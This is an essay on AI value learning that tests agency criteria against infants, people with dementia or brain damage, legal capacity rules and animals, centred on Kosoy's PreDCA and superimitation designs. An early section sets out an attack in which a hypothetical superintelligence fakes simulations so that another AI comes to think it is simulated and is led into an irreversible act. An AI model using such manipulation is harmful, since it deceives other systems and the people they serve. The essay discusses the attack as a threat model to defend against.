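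Kosoy's outline does not mention infants, so how the rule treats them has to be inferred. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) argue that *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, and if they are right, a baby may well pass a test of agency. Whether it is also a precursor seems to depend on where and when it lives. The engineer's baby could have screamed every night until she left the project. The definition requires only that some policy would have had that effect, not that any baby would adopt it. A baby of the same age in a distant fishing village probably had no such influence, and a baby born after the AI was switched on certainly had none. All three might get the same score for agency, but only the engineer's baby could have its wishes counted directly. The other two would depend on how much the human precursors care about them, as they do under the delegation reply.

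### Benign, malign or irrelevant

The classification step exists mainly because of an odd kind of attack, which Kosoy and Appel describe with two imaginary superintelligences. Kappa is an AI in our world, and Mu is in a hypothetical universe, where it runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. At first, Kappa can't tell whether it is in the real world or in one of these simulations. Mu can make the simulation the simpler explanation of what Kappa sees, so Kappa comes to believe it is in one. Mu then chooses when the simulation departs from reality, and the change leads Kappa to do something irreversible that benefits Mu. This can cause trouble even if Mu doesn't exist, as long as Kappa takes the possibility seriously.

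In a hypothesis of this kind, Mu is a precursor, because it could have declined to run the simulation. PreDCA would therefore classify the precursors in each hypothesis. It should label humans "benign", agents such as Mu "malign", and the animals and earlier AIs in our own past "irrelevant". The AI then discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Kosoy suggests basing the classification on the g measure, the computing power each agent seems to have, a rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. Kosoy lists the possibility that a good enough classifier may not be feasible among the approach's main weaknesses, and had no concrete plan for building one, since that requires knowledge from outside computer science.

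The sorting brings back the borderline cases, which now depend on both whether something is an agent and whether it is human. A dog labelled "irrelevant" gets only the weight that people give it. A newborn could end up in the same category if the classifier relied heavily on g, which is presumably low for someone with so little control over their body.

A wrong "malign" label could do more damage. The forum participant who sorted about twenty systems called Amazon an agent without hesitation. Suppose a company paid for the AI and could have cancelled it. If the agency test counts the company as an agent, the company is a precursor, and it is certainly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Under Kosoy's rough rule, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor like that, including the true one. Kosoy doesn't discuss companies, and a good classifier would presumably learn to label them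 "irrelevant". But the fourth premise of the harmlessness argument was that a verdict on some other system doesn't affect what an AI learns about adults, and in this design a verdict on a company could make the AI discard the only hypothesis in which those adults are real.

### Acting on what the precursors want

In the assistance step, the AI combines the utility functions of the benign precursors in each remaining hypothesis. Utility functions have no common scale, so someone has to choose one before they can be added. Kosoy also considers deciding what the AI should do by a vote among the hypotheses, with more weight given to the more probable ones.

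The proposal doesn't require people to be perfect agents. Kosoy suspects that a person with a finite g has a somewhat ambiguous utility function, and that the designers can probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by having the AI avoid risks. This is easier to accept for a competent adult than for a newborn. If g is low, many different goals may score almost equally well, and an arbitrary choice between them could decide most of what the AI does for the baby.

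*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also responds to the objection that humans have no utility function. It compares the concept to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers find useful even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. It adds that asking which AI we ought to build assumes that we have values and can choose according to them. Kosoy would therefore start with the simplest model, one person as one agent, and complicate it only if it clearly fails. This is a reasonable way to begin a theory, and it supports treating adults as agents for this purpose, but it doesn't limit what else we treat as an agent, since we can model a dog as a single agent too.

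### The agent nearest to the AI

Kosoy later narrowed the search from everybody who could have stopped the AI to one person, the user. The proposal picks the precursor that is causally nearest to the AI. Nearness depends on how much the AI's later observations would reveal about a person's actions if that person acted at random for a moment, and on how much the person's later observations would reveal about the AI's actions if the AI did the same. Someone who types a question and reads the answer a second later is very near, while an engineer who left the company two years ago is far away.

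*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the design physicalist superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but much better, for instance by computing faster. In its scenario, the AI starts running in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI puts on the screen, and the AI can see the user through a camera. They respond to each other more quickly and completely than either responds to anyone else.

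The AI imitates only the user's past, because otherwise it could make its job easier by changing the user into somebody who wants very little. PreDCA had a similar protection: it considered only the humans who existed before the AI could modify them. Since the design treats the user as a program, the AI can in principle work out what they would have done in situations they never faced. One commenter pointed out that an AI can know the past only through what is left of it, such as photographs and purchases, which somebody could destroy or fake. The summary's author expected a sufficiently capable AI to notice the tampering from the traces it leaves, but the commenter doubted that those traces would always be enough.

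A drawback of fixing the user in the past is that if she changes her mind about eating meat five years later, the AI has to take this into account only as much as her earlier self would have wanted. Kosoy says that once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to them no more than the utility function it inferred requires.

Choosing the nearest agent leaves the classifier much less to do, since nobody has to sort all of human history, but the agency test still needs a threshold. In the 2023 version, the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. According to a footnote, the designers must set the threshold correctly and make sure there are no other agents in the room, or they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's machine fuses him with a fly he hadn't noticed.

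Suppose the user's cat is asleep beside the keyboard. If the threshold for agency is low, the cat may count as a second user, though probably only if it wakes up and takes an interest in the screen. If the threshold is very high, even the user may not count. In both cases, the rule as written would make the AI discard the true hypothesis. The designers can keep the cat out of the room, and this is a serious point in favour of the harmlessness claim, because it shows that a design can sometimes exclude a borderline case. Exclusion would be harder if the user were a parent carrying a baby in a sling.

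It's also unclear how to extend the proposal to more than one user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader", but speculates that the AI might bring about cooperation between all the agents who could affect its creation. That would bring back something like the precursor rule, which treats the engineer's baby differently from the baby in the fishing village.

### A critic's doubts and Kosoy's answers

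The fullest published critique of PreDCA came from somebody who had also written a plain-language summary of it. The critic worried, among other things, that the AI would preserve its users' quirks along with their values, and so permanently affect the future. Kosoy replied that this kind of lock-in isn't a meaningful concern, because if the users want future generations to decide things for themselves, the AI learns that wish too. This seems right, but it depends on the AI distinguishing a user's values from their habits, which is the hard part.

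A critic also worried about the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, and another simulates a person who gets an electric shock if such a contradiction is found. Each program outputs a single yes or no, and their answers always match. Changing one answer therefore seems to change the other, so the AI might conclude that a person is suffering when only the search is running. Kosoy answered that simulating a person involves many other computations, such as everything the person says and does before the shock, so if none of those is running, there is no person. The critic accepted this.

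The critic also objected that an agent in the framework can place only positive value on computations, so running more of them never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel find that, for an agent that cares only about itself, death must be the worst possible outcome and an extra copy can never do harm. Most people would disagree, and they would give up a good deal to prevent a simulation of torture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that under one version of the design the AI might ignore such a wish. A later note on the same page reports a seemingly satisfactory solution, and a non-monotonic version of the theory, which drops the restriction, appeared in April 2025.

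The critic objected to the classifier, arguing that a rough model of human thinking would never be precise enough to keep out every imaginable attacker. Kosoy replied that the design might not need the model. The user and the AI see nearly the same things, so a simulation that fooled the AI would have to include the user. If they also start from similar assumptions, they should reach similar conclusions, and the AI would believe only what the user would believe on the same evidence. This argument is still a conjecture. When the critic said that there were too many possible attacks to rule out, Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where some protocols withstand every attack in a vast space as long as their assumptions hold.

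Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that contained only a crude version of the user, too crude to register as an agent. The AI might find that version convincing, though the user would not recognise it as themself. Kosoy suggested defining a "coarse-grained agent" and letting such things be candidates for the user. A crude copy of a person is a borderline case for the agency test, and the AI's protection against deception may depend on how the test classifies it.

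### The work since 2023

Kosoy now calls the design computational superimitation, or COSI. In 2023 it was still an informal sketch, and Kosoy ranked it below the general theory of agents that it needs. Kosoy's more recent work has mostly been on that theory, including recorded lectures and a paper on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once and is right if one of them is correct. This work lays foundations for an AI that learns reliably, but it doesn't provide a procedure for recognising the AI's user.

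A writer who found COSI's assumptions hard to question hoped that Kosoy's group would not decide on its own that it had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy answered that the group hopes to build one eventually, after much more theory and after tests on scaled-down models. They would support a worldwide moratorium that applied to them too. Without one, they would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. In that case, they would not wait for academic consensus.

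## Infants and people with impaired capacities

A value learner will have to deal with many people who don't clearly pass a test of agency, whether or not it uses one to find its user. The United Nations counts roughly 130 million births a year. The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and that nearly 10 million more develop it every year. Intellectual disability, which begins in childhood and limits both reasoning and everyday skills, affects about 1% of people, according to the American Psychiatric Association. Under the harmlessness claim, how the AI treats all these people depends on the values it is supposed to learn from healthy adults.

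### A baby and a mobile

Newborns will change how they suck on a dummy to hear their mother's voice, so some control over the world starts very early. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, measured this control more closely in sixteen babies aged three to four months. Each baby lay in a crib under a mobile while cameras tracked its feet. The mobile first hung still, and then the experimenter made it turn at moments unrelated to the baby's movements. Next, the experimenter ran ribbons from one of the baby's feet to a sensor, so that kicking turned the mobile and harder kicks turned it faster. Finally, the experimenter removed the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

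The babies moved 34% less when the mobile began turning by itself. With the ribbons on, the tethered foot travelled 6.4 metres in the first minute and 10.1 metres in the baby's most active minute. After the ribbons came off, it still travelled 10.3 metres a minute, although kicking no longer moved the mobile. Sloan and colleagues think the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to restart it. One boy almost doubled his kicking about a minute and a half after the ribbons went on, as if he had suddenly understood, while one girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

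A system passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The babies kicked differently when the ribbons changed the effect of a kick, so they probably pass a loose version of the test. *Making the World Behave*, a review of research with these mobiles, mentions computer simulations in which plain reinforcement learning produces the same rise in kicking without any grasp of cause and effect. The babies could still pass if they learned this way, since the mouse on the ice passes and also learned by repetition. But their learning would have to count as part of them. A finished AI policy generally fails the test because its learning took place outside it.

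Nobody has run Orseau and colleagues' test on a baby, and the result might depend on which minute of behavior is tested. Early in the tethered phase, a typical baby kicked for about three seconds, froze while the mobile turned, and kicked again once it stopped. The rule "freeze while something moves, otherwise kick" predicts this about as well as any goal does. The boy who caught on quickly then began to kick almost continuously while the mobile spun, which contradicts the rule but fits a desire to make the mobile turn. An observer could reasonably classify him as a device in the first minute and an agent in the third.

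The infant's goal is harder to identify. He may enjoy watching the mobile turn, or he may enjoy being the one who turns it. A robot that tried to help by keeping the mobile spinning would serve the first goal but frustrate the second.

### Acting on what something is worth

Psychologists often apply a stricter standard, under which an action is goal-directed only if it depends on how much the person wants the outcome now. Kenward, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Goal directedness and decision making in infants*, taught toddlers to get an object out of a box by pressing a button. They then made the object more valuable to some of them. When the object later disappeared, two-year-olds in this group were more likely than the other two-year-olds to press the button to get it back. At 14 and 19 months, the extra value made no difference. Kenward and colleagues suggest that the younger children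 may not have learned what the button did, may not have come to want the object more, or may have done both without using the two together to decide whether to press. Only the last explanation would mean that they couldn't make this kind of decision.

Even three- and four-year-olds can pass or fail depending on how they learned the task. In one experiment, 42 preschoolers touched butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons, then watched one of the cartoons repeatedly until they tired of it. Children who had learned with both butterflies in view then favoured the one that played the other cartoon, while those who had learned with one butterfly at a time touched both about equally. It would be odd to conclude that the second group were less capable of wanting things, particularly since adults who have practised enough also keep pressing a button for something they no longer want.

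Children can't take tests of consistency until they can compare a page of options. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave 31 second graders (aged seven), 42 sixth graders (aged eleven) and 55 undergraduates eleven lists, each offering different combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. Participants circled the combination they liked best on each list and took one of their choices home. The second graders averaged 4.3 choices that contradicted another of their choices, compared with 2.1 for the sixth graders, 2.0 for the undergraduates and 8.9 for choices made at random.

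| Age | What the children did | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 months | Kicked more when kicking turned a mobile | They probably pass a loose form of the causal test |
| 14 and 19 months | Did not try harder for an object that had gained value | No sign that they act on an outcome's current worth |
| 24 months | Tried harder for it | They act on an outcome's current worth |
| 7 years | 26% had no contradictions; average Afriat index 0.93 | Much more consistent than random choice |
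| 11 years | 62% had no contradictions; average index 0.96 | About as consistent as undergraduates |

Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because the pass rate depends on how hard the test is. They had first tried the test on economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory behind it and were anxious not to embarrass themselves. Most cared more about being consistent than about getting the snacks they liked, so they chose all crisps or all juice, and a value learner watching them would have learned more about their wish to avoid embarrassment than about their taste in snacks.

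Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, tested how consistently children aged 5 to 11 made choices about toys, sharing and lotteries. They conclude that improvements in reasoning and attention can't fully explain how consistency develops. The study's eleven-year-olds in Oregon were about as consistent as its undergraduates. Few parents would let an eleven-year-old decide whether to have an operation, so consistency isn't what makes people treat an adult's wishes as final.

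### Injured brains and steady preferences

The ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, is active when people judge what something is worth to them. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) found in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* that people with damage there were more likely to make inconsistent choices. This suggests that an injury can turn a healthy adult into a borderline case of agency.

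An inconsistent record of choices can arise in two ways. A person may have no ranking because they firmly prefer a landscape to a portrait, the portrait to a still life, and the still life to the landscape. Or they may always have a ranking, but one that shifts from day to day. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, distinguished the two by repeating the same choices 15 times. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people, who chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles.

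Their model lets a person use a different ranking for every choice. That allows for plenty of wavering, but it still rules some patterns out. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the chances of choosing each must satisfy

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

If someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If both figures are 60%, the minimum is only 20%, so the person could usually pick C over A without breaking the rule. With five items, more such rules apply, and only 5% of possible patterns satisfy them all.

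None of the people with ventromedial damage significantly broke the rules in any of the three categories, although four of the healthy people did when choosing between gambles. The injured group did waver more in their choices. When Yu and colleagues counted contradictions the older way, on a separate set of choices, they found rates of 9.9% for people with ventromedial damage and 5.7% for healthy people. So the same people look impaired by one measure of consistency and normal by another.

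This is encouraging for value learning, because these people have preferences that an AI could learn, and it mainly needs to observe more of their choices. If someone picks their favourite chocolate bar nine times in ten, about six choices are enough to identify it. If they pick it six times in ten, it takes about a hundred. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on such injuries, adds that the effects on consistency are small or absent and the patients still make decisions readily.

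Brain damage can improve a person's score on a test of agency based on expected utility. Suppose people can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people choose the chance of five million. This pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox, violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that people with a dementia that changes personality and behaviour avoid the contradiction, possibly because they don't anticipate regret. The same patients took more risks in another task. *Reduced decision bias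 and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports that people with medial prefrontal damage were also less biased in a betting experiment than healthy people, whose earlier bets influenced their later ones. An AI that used expected utility as its standard of agency might rate some of these patients as better agents than the relatives who look after them.

The most difficult case for a value learner comes from an experiment by Reber and colleagues, which Manohar and Akam (2017) discuss in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*. Participants pressed one key for sweet food and another for savoury, then ate as much as they could of one food. Healthy participants then pressed the key for that food less often. Six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex said they wanted the food less, as the healthy participants did, but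 pressed its key as often as before. An AI would therefore keep serving them that food if it learned from their actions, but stop if it relied on what they said.

Manohar and Akam point out that the machines kept delivering food during the final test, so the patients may have had trouble changing any habit, whatever they wanted. In either case, it seems right to go by what the patients say rather than which buttons they press. But that depends on a judgement about which part of the person is impaired, and we can't settle that from their button presses or their words.

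### Where healthy ends

Consistency also declines among people whom most doctors would call healthy. Chung, Tymula and Glimcher (2017), in *The Reduction of Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Gray Matter Volume*, tested people over 65 who scored at least 26 out of 30 on a common screening test for cognitive impairment. These older people were less consistent than younger adults. Within the group, the density of grey matter in one part of the frontal lobe predicted who was inconsistent, but age didn't. *Sources of lower financial decision making ability at older ages*, which draws on more than 4,000 members of a Dutch panel, found that age independently lowers consistency, with little sign that other kinds of cognitive or health decline explain the effect. Both findings could be right if the loss of grey matter is too slight for ordinary measures of health to detect.

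A minimum score would be a poor way for an AI to choose which people to learn from. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that people's scores differ too little for the measure to distinguish individuals well. A low score is also weak evidence that someone's wishes have changed. I.M. Matters' *Treatment preferences do not vary by cognitive function in older patients* (2021) compares patients with mild cognitive impairment to patients with normal cognition. Across a range of imagined illnesses, the patients with impairment rejected a median of 4.5 life-sustaining treatments and the others rejected a median of 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. In both groups, 80% wanted such treatment in their current health.

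### The earlier self and the later one

As dementia progresses, a person may start to want things they once firmly rejected. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Margo read mysteries without keeping her place, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

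Dworkin would honour the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes their life good as a whole. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to those convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her autonomy now lies in the choices she made when she could. Dworkin accepts that there may be other reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but says treating her would violate her autonomy.

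Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take each day as it comes and don't try to give their lives an overall shape. People also sign advance directives knowing little about what dementia will be like for them, and may be unable to revise them once they have it. Dresser adds that if memory and character change enough, the directive may come from someone who is in some sense a different person. She thinks policy should protect what patients can still enjoy and spare them suffering.

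*Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* asked older adults to rate their quality of life in imagined states of increasing impairment. The ratings were fairly stable over nine months, and most stable for severe dementia. This suggests that the earlier wishes of people who dread dementia are settled, which supports Dworkin. It doesn't answer Dresser, because people can be consistently wrong about a condition they have never been in.

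Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees with both of them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Many people with Alzheimer's disease lose the ability to see their lives as a whole but can still value things. Valuing differs from merely wanting, because someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. A smoker can want a cigarette and hope the craving goes away, but a mother doesn't usually hope to stop caring about her son. One of Jaworska's examples is a retired professor with Alzheimer's disease who cared about contributing to a psychologist's research and thought little of the games at his day centre. He needed help to act on that value, but it was still his own. Jaworska argues that respecting such a person's autonomy means acting on the values they have now, and that other people can do the planning they no longer can.

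A value learner would treat Margo differently under each view. Under Dworkin's, it should stop learning from her once she loses the ability to shape her life, and should then act on what it had already learned. It would withhold the antibiotics and keep her comfortable. Kosoy's later design also refers to its user as they were in the past, but does so to stop the AI from tampering with the user. But dementia usually develops over years, so the AI would have to choose a cut-off date.

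On Dresser's view, the AI should learn from what Margo enjoys and avoids now, and give her the antibiotics. This approach doesn't need a cut-off, but the AI will follow any change in her, including one caused by a new sedative or by the AI's own company.

Jaworska's view is the hardest for the AI to apply, because the AI has to find out whether Margo still values anything and whether any of those values bears on staying alive. It can't settle this by watching her paint, because someone can paint every morning out of habit, for pleasure, or because they think painting matters. None of the three agency tests would help either, because they are designed to detect a goal that her behaviour serves, not whether she would regret losing it. If she valued nothing, Jaworska's argument would no longer favour her present wishes, and the AI would have to rely on another view.

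The fourth premise of the harmlessness argument concerns verdicts on systems other than healthy adults, but Margo with dementia isn't obviously a different system from the healthy woman she used to be. The AI has known her for decades, and it will treat her current behaviour as further evidence about the same woman if it decides that she can still value things, or as a symptom of her dementia if it decides that she can't.

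Courts have already had to rule on this dispute. In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing while competent, but had since given mixed signals. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a written request, subject to conditions, even if the patient can no longer confirm it.

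### How the law decides

The law in England and Wales doesn't rely on a definition of an agent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult can decide for themselves until someone shows otherwise. Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, so a woman may be able to choose where to live but not how to invest her savings. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate a choice. An unwise choice doesn't by itself prove that she lacks capacity.

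Lawyers have found a workable procedure without agreeing on a theory, which supports the harmlessness claim. But they still need a test of capacity, and assessors disagree about who passes. In a trial with people who had dementia, people who had schizophrenia and healthy controls, one structured interview about consent to treatment matched experts' verdicts 75% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

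If an adult lacks capacity, the Act requires others to act in that person's "best interests". They must consider the person's beliefs, values, and past and present wishes, and consult the people who care for them. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each of these, so it leaves the choice between Dworkin and Dresser largely to whoever makes the decision. Many American states put more weight on "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the person would have chosen if able.

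A best-interests decision can follow the patient's wishes over the doctors' advice, although the standard has sometimes let doctors do what they think best. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, and expected him to die soon without the operation. He refused, partly because of religious experiences that the doctors regarded as symptoms, but he lacked the capacity to make that decision. The judge visited him in hospital and decided that forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests. The judge reasoned that the experiences had been part of him for so long that it made little sense to set them aside as merely an illness.

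The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. Article 12 says that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and that states must give them the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this article in General Comment No. 1, published in 2014. According to the committee, a state may not take away someone's right to decide because they fail a test of mental capacity, and must replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with systems that help them decide. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on the adult's best interests.

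Interpreting what a person wants when she cannot speak might mean asking friends what she used to enjoy, and noticing that she turns towards the window when the birds are singing. This is close to value learning for one person with very little data, so it has the same problem as the case of the tea drinker, whose order fits several readings of what she wants. Someone making a best-interests decision can choose between readings by asking which would be good for the person, but someone who has promised only to interpret her needs another reason to prefer one, and could easily bring in their own idea of what is good for her without noticing.

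Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015) criticized the General Comment in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, arguing that a ban on all involuntary treatment would endanger other rights, including those to health and life, for people in a severe mental health crisis. Several governments had already said that they read Article 12 as permitting substitute decisions in some circumstances. In 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler argued that a person's "will" and "preferences" can conflict, if their will is the set of values they have held for a long time and their preferences are what they ask for today. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder who has spent years saving for her children may spend the money during a manic episode. Szmukler thinks others may sometimes intervene to protect her will from her preferences, provided that the same rule applies to everyone, disabled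 or not. Applying this distinction to Margo would raise the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser again.

The committee's standard applies to adults. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child's best interests remain a primary consideration, and children who can form views have a right to express them and to have them taken seriously according to their age and maturity. So even the strongest critics of the best-interests standard have not offered a replacement for it in the case of babies.

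### Leaving it to parents and carers

Delegation works fairly well for babies. Most parents want their baby to be fed, warm and free from pain, and a robot that has learned this from them will do a good deal for the baby without having to judge whether the baby is an agent. The baby also has no earlier self whose wishes could conflict with its present ones. Delegation works less well when parents don't care, or care in a way that harms the child. Courts have overruled parents who refused a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. A robot that learned only from those parents would have refused it too, while one that learned from adults in general might have overruled them. The reply therefore depends on which adults the robot learns from, and the phrase "healthy adults" leaves that open.

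In an attractive version of the delegation reply, an AI could ask each healthy adult how it should treat them if they later develop dementia. Nobody else would have to decide, and the AI would learn only from clear cases. But this gives the earlier self complete authority over the later one, so anybody who accepts it has already sided with Dworkin. It also offers nothing to people who have had a severe intellectual disability since birth, because they never had an earlier self who could leave instructions.

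Otherwise the decision falls to carers, who often misjudge how the person is doing. Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, note that earlier studies of people living at home found only limited agreement between their own reports and other people's. *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia* found that carers rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did, as in previous research. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, by contrast, cites a study in which nursing staff tended to overestimate residents' well-being. Because these errors can go in either direction, an AI can't just add a fixed correction to carers' reports.

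Carers also have interests of their own. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another whose interests differ. A daughter who hasn't slept properly for months may want her father to have a sedative at night, and may sincerely believe that he wants it too. She may be right, and her own need for sleep matters either way. But an AI that learns his wishes through her can't tell how much of her request reflects what he wants.

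People who stop answering for themselves sometimes start again. In *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, Block and Roberts (2025) studied the preferences of 357,321 residents of American nursing homes, each recorded twice in 2019. For 40,799 residents, a different person answered the second time. In about 46% of these cases, a family member or the staff took over from the resident, and in about 34%, the resident resumed answering. An AI that switched to the carers' answers and never checked again would have kept ignoring residents who could answer for themselves.

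Affection doesn't always solve the problem either. Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down's syndrome in Virginia, had a job in a thrift shop and wanted to live with the friends who ran it. Her mother and stepfather thought she would be safer under guardianship, and she spent months in group homes, away from her work and her friends. In 2013 a judge allowed her to move in with the friends, who became her guardians for a year while they helped her prepare to make her own decisions. An AI that had learned what her parents wanted for her would have kept her in a group home, although she could say where she wanted to live.

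## Animals

Unlike Jenny Hatch, animals can't tell a court where they want to live, but revealed-preference consistency requires only choices. Economists have tested animals for it since at least 1975, when John Kagel and colleagues gave rats and pigeons a limited budget of lever presses. The animals' choices mostly fitted a utility function.

### Monkeys with money

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchin monkeys to trade aluminium discs for food. A monkey entered a small chamber and found a tray of 12 discs. An experimenter stood on each side, with a dish of food in one hand and the other hand held out for a disc. The experimenter who got the disc lowered the dish. One offered apple, and the other offered grapes or gelatin cubes, whichever the monkey liked about as much as apple.

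Once three monkeys had settled into steady habits, the apple seller began giving two pieces per disc. The researchers also cut each monkey's budget so that it could afford roughly what it used to buy and little more. A consistent chooser should then buy at least as much apple as before.

| Monkey | Discs per session | Share spent on apple | Pieces of apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FL | 12, then 10 | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
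| NN | 12, then 10 | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 12, then 9 | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

All three monkeys passed, but the test was easy. A monkey that ignored prices and gave half its discs to each side would have gone from 6 pieces to 9 or 10, and would also have passed. AG did almost exactly this. It may have liked to spend half its income on each food, or it may not have been paying attention, and we can't tell which from its purchases. The researchers later dropped it from the study because it had become unresponsive.

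Five monkeys then chose between two apple sellers, who each gave one piece half the time and two pieces the other half. One seller displayed one piece and sometimes added another, while the other displayed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys made 71% of their trades with the seller who sometimes added a piece. In another test, both sellers always gave one piece, but one of them first displayed two and removed one. The monkeys made 79% of their trades with the other seller. People are also more sensitive to losses than to equal gains, and Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos suggest that humans and capuchins inherited this from a common ancestor.

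A value learner would have the same trouble here as with the tea drinker. A helpful AI should avoid taking food away in front of the monkey if the monkey really dislikes watching that happen, but should just give it more apple if the monkey is misjudging how much it will get to eat.

### A worm on a budget

William Harbaugh, who tested children with crisps and juice, later helped to test worms that have only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) clamped each worm by the middle and left its head free to swing between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other. Electrodes recorded each contraction of the worm's throat, and the researchers treated these contractions as the worm's money. Doubling the density of a food halved its price, because each contraction then brought in twice as many bacteria.

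The worms ate more of a food when it was less dilute, and when the better food was dilute enough, they took most of their gulps from the worse one. Across seven combinations of price (how dilute each food was) and budget, their average choices contained no contradictions.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because each of the 203 worms faced only one combination, for 12 minutes, and so could not make inconsistent choices. The consistency is in the average choices of many worms. Random choices would also have passed this test 87% of the time, but would pass the harder set of eleven budgets that Harbaugh had used with children only 6% of the time. Katzen and colleagues calculate that worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing the harder test, but this is a prediction from a curve fitted to the seven budgets.

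The worm seems to do all this by bending its head further towards the better food, so it spends more time eating there. Katzen and colleagues prove that anything choosing between two foods will pass the test, without any reasoning, if it always spends a larger share on a food when that food gets relatively cheaper. They distinguish "technical" rationality, which means only that choices are consistent with one another, from "psychological" rationality, which means reaching them by logical thought.

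Other experiments also give mixed results. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025) found that worms value food less when it is hard to eat, much as economic models predict. But when worms choose between smells, a fair number of their preferences are circular, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans* (2019) traces some of the worm's irrational behaviour to effects inside single sensory neurons. Worms, like the Chinese supermarket customers, may look more consistent in one setting than in another.

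Passing a consistency test shows that an animal's choices follow a pattern, which an AI could learn and act on. It doesn't show that the animal feels anything when it goes without food, or that it values food in Jaworska's sense, which involves thinking it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. It would be surprising if a worm could think that, and nobody knows whether a capuchin can.

### Species overlap

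A defender of the harmlessness claim can set worms aside by arguing that healthy adults have something more than consistent tastes, but no capacity of this kind separates all humans from all animals. Any capacity demanding enough to exclude every animal, such as planning a life or judging one's own desires, also excludes newborns, some people with severe intellectual disabilities and people in the last stages of dementia. Capuchins, dogs and probably chickens share the capacities that all these people have, such as feeling discomfort or liking one thing more than another. Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, though some, including Oscar Horta, prefer "species overlap", which doesn't imply that any human is marginal.

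The argument doesn't by itself show that an AI should learn from dogs. Somebody could accept it and have the AI learn only from healthy adults. That treats the newborn and the dog alike, so the harmlessness claim is at least consistent here. The argument is a problem for people who want to give newborns, but not dogs, a direct say because of what newborns are like.

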